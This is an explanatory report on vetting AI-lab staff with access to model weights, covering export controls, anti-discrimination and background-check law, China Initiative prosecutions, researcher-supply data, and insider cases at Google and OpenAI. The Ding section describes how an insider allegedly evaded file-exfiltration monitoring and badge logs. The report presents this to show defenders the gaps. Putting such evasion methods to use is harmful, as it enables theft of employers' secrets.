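Travel needs a separate plan. The *SEAD 3 Toolkit* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tells ODNI staff to expect no privacy abroad and warns that foreign agents may pose as legitimate contacts. Mei could leave her work laptop in California, and the company could automatically suspend her permissions until she returns, so that an officer who detained her in Chengdu could not make her log in. Doing this for every traveller with sensitive access would avoid singling her out.

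The company could also avoid advertising which employees work with weights, help an employee's parents move abroad if they wish, and agree in advance whom to call if someone threatens them. Nevo's proposal for direct contact between employees and the government would help. An employee who reports a threat should keep their pay and their job even if they temporarily lose access, because otherwise they have a reason to stay silent.

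Even good support may fail, because a parent under threat may beg Mei not to tell anyone, and the American government can do little to protect a family in Chengdu. It may be reasonable to choose someone less exposed to such pressure for the few jobs whose holders could release the weights with one accomplice. The employer can tell Mei the actual reason, the danger to her family, and let her continue with other research.

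### How deemed exports use nationality

American export controls start from a person's legal status instead of their individual ties. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or asylee.

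Suppose a chip company wants to show an engineer in Texas how to make a controlled component. If the engineer is a German citizen on a work visa, the company has to check whether it would need a licence to send the same information to Germany. It may need a licence for a Chinese colleague in the same office but not for the German engineer. Showing someone a drawing or explaining it aloud can count as a release of the information.

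The ordinary civilian export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, are based on a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If Mei became a Canadian citizen, a release to her would count as an export to Canada. If she became a permanent resident of the United States, it would no longer be a deemed export. Either way, her parents would still live in Chengdu, where a Chinese officer could still pressure them.

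The OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device, who has pleaded not guilty, is a Saudi citizen with permanent US residence, according to Mint. Because of his permanent residence, the deemed-export rule would not have restricted his work.

It is harder to say whether AI developers need licences for their foreign staff, because the rule covers only controlled technology. A researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive controlled information in its answer, even if the model itself is uncontrolled. Khawam and Schnabel, who research export controls on AI, make this point in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the law and policy website Just Security. A developer can't always tell in advance which answers will contain controlled information.

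### The letter to Anthropic

In a letter to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before the company gave any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Fable 5 was a publicly released version of Mythos that blocked cybersecurity tasks. The letter expressly covered deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

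Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. They lost access to both models regardless of their jobs or how carefully Anthropic had vetted them.

The company's statement refers to any "foreign national", while the letter uses the legal term "foreign person". Permanent residents are foreign nationals but not normally foreign persons under export law. If the letter's term has its usual meaning, a British researcher on a work visa would lose access, while a Chinese researcher with permanent residence would keep it.

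The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a narrow "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said other public models could do the same things. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that nearly all the public information was second-hand. A single-source report suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had used Mythos, but Anthropic said the government had never raised that issue. Neither explanation involved misconduct by Anthropic's foreign staff, so the order is not evidence that they were a danger.

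The legal grounds were also unusual. The letter cited a power to control new technologies and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the second rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to people of every foreign nationality. The firm also called it novel to treat remote use of a model as an export. Commerce had said in three earlier advisory opinions that remote access to software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

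On June 26 a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's conclusion that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The letter did not cover Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after a review. Anthropic's foreign staff had therefore been barred from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18 days.

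Most research projects can tolerate a two-week interruption. Such an interruption would be much more serious if the only people who knew how to repair a model's safeguards were foreign persons. Even a developer that vets staff individually should therefore make sure that an order based on legal status could not leave an essential job empty.

### The case for barring some nationals

Some American politicians would go further and permanently exclude people from certain countries. Their most detailed arguments concern the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which do both open science and weapons work. *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*, from Senator James Lankford's office, includes a letter from senators who want to bar Chinese nationals from the laboratories' sites, information and technology. The department approved access for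 about 3,200 Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2024, not counting permanent residents.

The senators say vetting is not enough because the department's counterintelligence staff cannot keep up with the number of people, China conceals links to the Communist Party, and the Chinese government can compel even an honest scientist to reveal what they know.

The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) describes the GATE Act, a bill that would extend the idea to more countries. It would bar Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals from all 17 national laboratories and withdraw existing approvals. The Energy Secretary could grant a waiver if the benefits outweighed the risks, but would have to inform Congress within 30 days. Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department official, had proposed a similar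 default ban with exceptions at a Senate hearing that Han reported.

AI companies face the same political pressure. In April 2026 Senators Banks and Grassley asked nine of them how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of those employees could access model weights, and which jobs were closed to Chinese nationals. According to the article by Khawam and Schnabel, The Information reported that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models. Objections from the industry kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

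The senators' first reason is weak for a developer that has already limited access. If 20 of the 100 people who work directly with weights were Chinese nationals, investigating them for 30 hours each would take 600 hours, less than half a year's work for one investigator. The second reason is stronger, because a private company can hardly check for concealed party links. But it is also a reason to seek help from intelligence agencies, which might know about those links.

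Coercion is the best argument for a bar based on nationality, since a person of excellent character may still give in to save a parent. But the argument applies just as much to a naturalized American whose parents live in China, whom the proposed bans would not cover, and less to a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. A bar is cheap and predictable, and would probably keep out some people whom China could coerce. It would also exclude many people whom China could not coerce, and an intelligence service could respond by recruiting a citizen of another country.

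The FBI distinguishes the Chinese government from the people it might exploit. MeriTalk quotes the FBI as saying that "the adversary is not the Chinese people or people of Chinese descent".

### Technology control plans with graded vetting

Khawam and Schnabel think developers can manage foreign access without a blanket ban. They propose a technology control plan, which is a company's written rules on who may see export-controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities already use such plans. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in a plan.

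Other companies log who opens a controlled file, but an AI developer would have to log more than that because its models can generate controlled information that was never stored in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. These logs would not cover weights that someone copied to a private machine, so the plan also needs the limits on copying that the SL5 Task Force proposes.

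They would then match the depth of vetting to a person's access:

| Access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most jobs, with no sensitive access | Legal status and government lists of restricted people |
| Queries to unreleased models, or tests of dangerous weapons and hacking abilities | A deeper review of substantive contacts |
| Ability to move raw weights or disable safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny, with clearance-style criteria, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting for the most sensitive jobs |

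Mei would go through the deeper contacts review if she could run only approved code on the weights, and the most rigorous checks if she could move them. The developer would judge her connections and conduct, and her nationality would matter mainly where export law required a licence. This approach is fairer than a ban based on nationality and more likely to reveal an American colleague's secret contract with a foreign company, as long as the developer asks citizens the same questions.

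The plan cannot remove every restriction based on nationality. Some exceptions allow companies to share controlled civilian technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China. The employer must apply for a licence for each Chinese citizen, send a résumé and keep the employee away from the controlled work until the government decides. The rules are stricter for weapons-related technical data, where the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel would keep these employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but would let them use models in general.

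The proposal also has a weakness in using section 126.18 as a model for judging people by their contacts. That section's presumption against contacts with people from China would catch most recent Chinese emigrants. A developer could avoid this problem in its internal rules, but if the Commerce Department adopted the section unchanged for AI companies, the result might be almost the same as a nationality ban and require more paperwork.

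### The November rule

The Commerce Department published a rule in November 2026 that concerns chips rather than staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop foreign companies from avoiding chip controls by renting computing power in other countries.

The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this removed the export classification that had specifically controlled the weights of advanced models. As of early December, the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a general rule on which foreign employees may work with weights.

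Without one, a developer has to plan for both ordinary licence requirements and another sudden letter. The developer needs an accurate list of which employees are foreign persons and a way to suspend their access to one model without shutting it down for everyone. The list should stay with the export-control staff, because a hiring manager who used it to avoid employing foreign persons could break discrimination law.

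## Employment law, discrimination and the supply of researchers

An American employer may generally refuse someone a job, or access to a system, for any reason the law does not forbid. An AI developer can turn down an engineer who lied about a previous job or hid a paid post at a foreign university, without proving that the engineer is dangerous. But federal and state laws forbid some reasons for refusal and limit how an employer may gather information about people. Most leading American developers are based in California, where these limits are among the strictest in the country.

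### What an employer may ask

Many of the limits on a private employer's checks have exceptions for jobs that the government regulates:

| Subject | Limit on a commercial developer in California | Exception for regulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal convictions | The developer may ask only after a conditional job offer, and must weigh each conviction against the duties of the job | The limit does not apply where a law requires a criminal record check |
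| Credit history | The developer may use a credit report only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets | An employer may get a report for any job where a law requires the information |
| Past cannabis use | The developer may not ask about it or penalize use outside work | The ban does not cover jobs that need a federal background investigation or clearance |
| Mental health | The developer may not ask before a job offer, and needs a job-related reason to examine current staff | Federal safety rules can require an assessment, as they do at nuclear power plants |
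| Lie-detector tests | The developer may not require one | Federal agencies may test some defence and intelligence contractors' staff |

No American law requires developers to vet people because they have access to commercial model weights, so developers can rarely use the exceptions in employment law. A developer that repeatedly gave current staff the kind of psychological assessments used at nuclear plants would have to show that these were necessary for their jobs. It might be able to do so for a custodian who can copy every model, but probably not for a whole research department.

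The SL5 Task Force's proposed "Private SF-86" would also need changes. If Laura, the clearance applicant, applied to a commercial developer in California, the company could not ask about her cannabis use. It could ask about her father in Brazil, but only if it asked everyone seeking the same access about relatives abroad. Asking only people with foreign names or accents would be discrimination.

### Citizenship and national origin

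Section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act, forbids employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, recruit or dismiss. This ban protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on work visas. A developer that refused to hire any visa holders would therefore not violate the ban on citizenship-status discrimination.

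Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does protect visa holders. It forbids employers with at least 15 employees to discriminate by race, national origin (the country a person or their ancestors came from) and certain other characteristics. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that refusing to hire non-citizens is not in itself national-origin discrimination. A developer that refused only Chinese citizens would struggle to rely on that ruling, because it would be singling out one country. Even a policy against all visa holders is risky in California, where federal courts have let non-citizens sue private companies over such exclusions under section 1981, an older civil rights law.

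Title VII also covers decisions about existing employees. If a developer kept Mei, the interpretability researcher with parents in Chengdu, on its payroll but barred her from the weights because she was born in China, she could still sue. The Supreme Court ruled in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm, but the harm need not be serious. The developer would have a much better defence if it had considered Mei's travel and contacts and applied the same test to her American colleagues.

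A test applied to everybody may still be unlawful if it excludes one group far more often and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. A strict reading of the substantive-contacts test from the arms export rules could easily exclude recent Chinese emigrants far more often than other people. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still bring them.

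Both statutes have exceptions for government requirements. Under section 1324b, an employer may discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII lets an employer refuse to employ someone who has not met the requirements of a national security program under a statute or executive order. Neither exception covers a developer's own security policy or a voluntary standard such as the SL5 Task Force's. A defence contract may require citizens for the work it covers, but it does not justify excluding non-citizens from work on a separate commercial model.

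Export law gives employers less help with vetting than many employers assume. The main export regulations restrict what a company may show a foreign person, but they contain no hiring requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's employer fact sheet *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic likewise restricted access to two models without ordering the company to dismiss anyone.

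### The General Motors settlement

A company can break discrimination law while trying to obey export law, even if it never refuses to hire foreigners. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department announced a settlement with General Motors on April 18, 2023. GM had been checking which new employees were "U.S. persons", the export-law term for everyone who is not a foreign person.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource*, General Motors required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment until at least September 2021. The company did not need the passport, because permanent residents are already U.S. persons under export law. Refugees have the same status, and for them, getting a passport from the country they had fled could be impossible or dangerous.

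General Motors also combined its export check with Form I-9, which every American employer uses to record that a new employee may work in the country. Employees have the right to choose which valid documents to show for that form, but from at least July 2019 until May 2021 the company demanded particular documents from non-citizens. It agreed to pay $365,000, train its staff, separate the two checks and accept monitoring by the Justice Department. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to *General Motors settles DoJ claims of immigration-related bias* (van der Luit-Drummond, 2023).

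An AI developer that needs a list of foreign persons on its staff could easily make the same mistake. In a fact sheet, the Justice Department advises employers to carry out the export check only for jobs that involve controlled material, explain why they are asking for documents and store copies apart from the I-9 files. It also warns them not to advertise such jobs as open only to citizens. JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements* adds that the department objects to simple policies of hiring only U.S. persons. Another article on JD Supra explains that if a foreign candidate needs a licence, the department expects the employer to allow a reasonable time to get one.

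How strictly the government enforces these rules depends on who is in office. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export law to discourage refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs. The department moved to drop the case in February 2025. Rejected applicants can still file their own complaints, so a developer would be unwise to treat the change as permission to ignore the rules.

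### Reports from outside investigators

Many employers hire a specialist firm to check an applicant's past. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, covers the resulting report even if it contains nothing about credit. An employer must:

- tell the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get written permission;
- give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before refusing them because of anything in it;
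- send a notice after the refusal that names the firm and explains how to dispute the report.

If the applicant disputes a fact, the background-check firm generally has 30 days to investigate and correct any error. Congress allowed federal agencies, but not private developers, to withhold the applicant's copy of the report during a national security investigation. The agency head must first find in writing that disclosure would, for example, endanger someone's life or compromise classified information.

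California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act goes further. It applies to reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer must name the investigating firm and describe what it will look for. Applicants can tick a box to get a copy of the report, whether or not they get the job. The firm may not report convictions more than seven years old unless a regulator requires the employer to check for them. An applicant whose rights the employer violates can claim their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

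The seven-year limit affects any developer that wants to imitate the select agent program, in which a felony conviction disqualifies a person for life. A developer running a voluntary version in California could not learn from a commercial report that an applicant had served a short sentence for fraud twelve years ago.

People need to see these reports so they can catch cases of mistaken identity. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report listed him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. His lawsuit came to cover 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and TransUnion had sent the alerts on 1,853 of them to businesses. The risk of such errors is high for people with Chinese names, because many names that differ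 in Chinese characters are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. Without a copy of her report, an engineer might never learn that a company had confused her with a military researcher in another city.

### Secret checks and the proposals to allow them

Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that the duty to share reports in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. He told senators that a company should not show candidates its counterintelligence assessments of them. He asked Congress to override the California law and give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check for foreign influence. He also proposed making these checks compulsory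 for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

Keeping the investigators' report secret would help against infiltrators. An infiltrator who reads that the investigators doubted a particular former employer can tell their intelligence service to build a better cover story for the next applicant. The report might also reveal which databases the investigators use and which they have missed.

But Lyons overstates how much the California law prevents. The law covers reports from outside firms, so a developer can have its own staff interview referees. In-house checks are not entirely secret, because the developer must usually share any public records its staff collect, and California's general privacy law gives people access to much of the data an employer holds about them. Both the federal and the California reporting laws let an outside firm withhold the identities of the people it interviewed.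 They also relax the rules when an employer suspects an employee of misconduct, so a developer does not have to warn a suspected thief before investigating. Lyons's objection applies mainly to routine checks on people who are not under suspicion.

Overriding the California law would not achieve the secrecy he wants either, because the federal act would still require the company to give someone a copy of the report before refusing them because of it. Congress would have to amend the federal act as well, and this would most hurt innocent applicants with an error in their file.

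In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel suggest a narrower override, in which Congress would suspend only the procedural rules that obstruct vetting, and only for defined sensitive jobs at AI companies. The override could be narrower still if developers continued to show candidates the facts in a report, such as jobs, convictions and company directorships, and withheld only the investigators' analysis. Candidates could then correct a mistaken identity without learning the investigators' reasoning.

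Khawam and Schnabel also consider leaving sensitive information with the government, which would send the developer a recommendation about access. That would avoid giving a private company an intelligence file, and a federal agency is not a commercial reporting firm under the California act. However, the developer might not be able to defend itself if a rejected candidate sued for discrimination, because the Title VII exception requires a formal security program and a voluntary partnership may not count as one. The candidate would be even worse off, unable to contest evidence that the developer had not seen. Congress could provide something like the special advocate that British employment tribunals sometimes appoint, a lawyer with security clearance who reads the secret evidence and argues for the person concerned.

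Different rules apply to Google DeepMind in London and to developers' offices in the European Union. Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so an employer normally may not reject someone for being a Chinese citizen. The Act makes an exception for action to protect national security, and a private employer can rely on it without a government order if it can persuade a tribunal that the action was proportionate. A basic British criminal record check reveals only unspent convictions. Data protection law in Britain and the EU requires a legal basis for each check, forbids employers to collect more data than they need and normally lets people see their data. Consent is a weak basis because an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse. In the EU, a private employer may process criminal records only where EU or national law authorizes it, so a developer that has signed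 the EU Code may not be able to run the same background check in every country.

### Prosecutions under the China Initiative

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to combat economic espionage, is the best-known recent American attempt to find people who were secretly helping China. Many of its academic cases concerned researchers who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. The program investigated and prosecuted people rather than screening job applicants, but it shows what can happen when officials look for a national threat among people with legitimate foreign connections.

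*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied the effects of the China Initiative on scientists of Chinese descent. Its 2022 preprint reported that about 150 academic scientists had been openly investigated and two dozen charged. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* reports that most of those charged were of Chinese origin. In late 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 defendants, including people outside academia, and found that nearly 90 percent of the 148 were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted by then, though many of the others had cases pending or were outside the country.

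Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among the most prominent people charged. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021 for allegedly failing to disclose connections to China. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard, of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university. A check of outside income might have revealed that work, but a bar on Chinese nationals would not have excluded him.

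The US Department of Justice ended the China Initiative under that name in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who reviewed the program as head of the National Security Division, said he had not found that prejudice drove its decisions, but accepted that it had created a harmful perception of bias. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote that four years of work had produced very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had reached China.

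When investigators treat undisclosed ties to China as a warning of espionage, people of Chinese heritage are affected most, as their high share among defendants shows. That share does not prove bias, because China's recruitment programs approach many scientists of Chinese origin. But people with more lawful contacts have more to disclose and more chances to make a mistake. An AI developer that asks about contacts will have the same problem, even if it asks everyone the same questions.

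### The survey of scientists of Chinese descent

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
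| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have held one) | 45% |
| Are afraid of conducting research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome | 35% |

The sample was not random. The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's case, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that this would exaggerate the effect of the China Initiative, although two similar surveys had largely consistent results. The survey is therefore better evidence that fear was common than of its exact prevalence. The scientists who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian violence (65 percent) almost as often as government investigations (67 percent).

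Of the 445 respondents who intended to stop applying for grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. A developer with a long disclosure form could frighten honest applicants in the same way, especially those who have lived in several countries. The developer could reduce this fear by letting applicants correct answers without penalty before a set date and rejecting only those who had clearly lied.

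Many scientists who consider leaving the United States stay. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford University brief on the same research, reports that the number of scientists of Chinese descent who left the country rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Departures grew by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and by 2021 two thirds of those who left were going to China. The researchers identified departing scientists by Chinese surnames and changes in the addresses on their papers. Departures were already rising before the initiative began in 2018 because China offered better funding and jobs, and the pandemic disrupted later years, so the initiative probably caused only part of the increase.

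Research can also suffer even when no researchers leave. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health into undisclosed foreign ties. American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in their field afterwards, and their work had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed had lost access to their funding for several years. Only about half of the 12 were of Chinese heritage, so judging people by their contacts can also discourage people who would not be affected by a nationality rule.

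### How many leading researchers come from abroad

*Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified the leading AI researchers at American institutions. It combined lists of the 100 most published, the 100 most cited and the 100 with the highest h-index, which measures both output and citations. The lists overlapped, so the total was 217 people. Of these, 70 percent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and 50 (23 percent) came from China.

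The 70 percent figure describes an established academic elite better than it describes the engineers who train models at OpenAI or Anthropic today. CSET ranked people by papers from 2010 to 2021 and checked their careers in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. About 74 percent had worked at universities while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired. CSET also counted anyone with a foreign degree, including Americans who had studied abroad.

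MacroPolo, the former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied a broader and somewhat younger group. Its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, in December 2022. It found that 47 percent of these researchers worldwide had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Among those at American institutions, 38 percent had a first degree from China and 37 percent had one from the United States, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*.

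The one-point difference is well within the margin of error. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of 7 percentage points for a sample of 867 authors, and the margin is wider for authors in a single country. Khawam and Schnabel mistakenly apply the 38 percent figure to all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, but it covers only US-based authors in 2022.

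Someone who took a first degree in Beijing may since have become an American citizen or permanent resident, and whether a ban on Chinese nationals covered them would depend on how the government defined "Chinese national". Such a ban would therefore probably exclude well under 38 percent of researchers. No leading developer publishes a figure for its own staff.

Most Chinese-born researchers who reach the United States stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions (41 of them in companies), ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The period covered most of the China Initiative and the pandemic, so fear did not cause a general exodus from this group.

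The ten who went to China still mattered, since they included Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to found Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) argues that the contest for researchers is largely zero-sum, because each researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China. That argument fits Yang's case well, but it is too simple for researchers who would otherwise go to Canada or Britain.

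Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about people who never come to the United States. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Much of the change reflects the growth of China's universities and AI companies. American visa rules and suspicion may have contributed, but nobody can measure how many students chose Beijing because they expected American employers to distrust them.

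### Vetting individuals and excluding nationalities

Critics of strict vetting often cite recruitment figures that mostly measure what the United States could lose by excluding people from certain countries. A developer that investigates individuals instead can still hire most of those people. However, individual investigations cause delays, take up investigators' time, lead to mistaken refusals and deter candidates who do not want to be questioned about their debts. No public study appears to measure how many AI researchers would turn down a job because of such questions.

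Suppose a developer needs 20 custodians for its weights. If a third of qualified candidates refuse the check and 5 percent of the rest fail it, the developer has to approach about 32 people. If a nationality rule also excluded a third of candidates before the check began, it would have to approach about 47. These rates are invented, but they show how each exclusion multiplies the number of people the developer must approach. The nationality rule increases that number without making the check any better at judging the remaining candidates.

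Supporters of exclusion can reply that only a small group needs access to weights, so nearly all foreign researchers could still have interesting work under a ban. Even if 100 people could run their own code on the weights, as RAND's benchmark would allow, they would be only 5 percent of the staff at a company of 2,000. Administrators and custodians of the weights also need different skills from people who publish at NeurIPS, and statistics about famous researchers are little evidence of how hard these staff are to replace.

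This reply works well for custodians but less well for training engineers and interpretability researchers, who need direct access and may have rare skills. A ban would also have to cover many more people if a developer wanted to protect its research secrets or followed the SL5 Task Force's current rule that everyone connected to protected information must work in a Red Zone. People outside the restricted group may still leave if they see that they can never join it. In the China Initiative survey, more than 900 respondents felt unsafe, about six times the number of academics openly investigated. Losing access to a server is much less frightening than a criminal charge, so a ban at one company would probably cause less alarm, but some of that alarm would spread to people outside the jobs concerned.

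When few staff have access to the weights, a developer can assess each person individually without much work, so it has little need to use nationality as a substitute. A nationality rule would save more work in a group of 2,000, but it would also exclude far more people.

Even Lyons, who wants much more screening, does not ask Congress to bar Chinese nationals. He says they are often the first victims of the Chinese system and that the United States has a decisive advantage in its ability to attract foreign talent, including Chinese talent. He also proposes protection for researchers who report coercion. His proposals would probably still burden people with family in China the most, particularly if they could not see the reports about them.

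Developers could replace much of this guesswork with data by recording how many candidates withdraw when they learn about a check, how many fail it and how long it takes, then publishing the aggregate figures. Comparing the results by national origin would show whether a test that looks neutral excludes one group far more often than others, though the company would need to keep the national-origin data from the people who decide on access.

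## What vetting catches and what it misses

AI developers don't publish how many candidates fail their checks, so most of the public evidence about vetting comes from people it did not stop. Three cases at AI companies are documented in enough detail to compare what the employer could have known at hiring with what later happened or allegedly happened. Only one has led to a criminal conviction.

### Linwei Ding at Google

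Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Trial evidence showed that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had worked at Google for roughly three years when he began copying. An Axios article written soon after the indictment dated the first thefts to 2021, but the trial evidence is a better guide. Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding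 his own.

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a background investigation in 2019 would have found a reason to refuse Ding. While working at Google, he acted as chief executive of a second company and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied for a government talent plan in Shanghai. A yearly check on outside jobs might have exposed some of this in 2023, but much of the copying would already have happened.

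Google noticed Ding's copying in December 2023, and a company investigator interviewed him, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), which draws on several news reports. The first copying had taken place about 19 months earlier. Ding resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing.

According to the same article, he allegedly avoided notice by copying material into a note-taking program, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. While he was in China, a colleague allegedly scanned his badge at Google's headquarters. These were allegations from 2024, but they show how someone might defeat two common forms of monitoring. Software that looks for company files leaving the network may not recognize the text in a new format, and a building's entry log records only that a badge was scanned, not who scanned it.

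The secrets in the Ding case concerned Google's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of them into a supercomputer, not model weights. A developer that vetted only people with access to weights might never have screened Ding.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, in July 2025, the same month the Financial Times reported that the company had recently increased its vetting. His LinkedIn profile listed a degree from MIT and five years at Meta, according to the Hindustan Times article *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*. He had been a permanent US resident since 2020.

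His work for a Saudi investment firm was also public. Raed Ventures, in Riyadh, named him a venture partner in 2023. Its website lists him alongside a member of the Saudi royal family, according to La Nación's *Surgen más datos sobre el empleado de OpenAI*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report. An investigator could have found the connection with a web search and asked about it. But many engineers advise investors in the country where they grew up, and the role alone would have been a weak reason to refuse him a job.

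Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI employee began recording meetings in September 2026, about 14 months after he joined. On September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room that only executives and their assistants could book. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the device about two days earlier, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

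Staff then put a camera in the room, and on October 5 it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. That day they found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification. The FBI arrested him on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

In a November filing, prosecutors added that the engineer's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of conversations recorded at OpenAI throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If they are right, he had been recording for weeks before anyone found the device. Prosecutors also say he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government.

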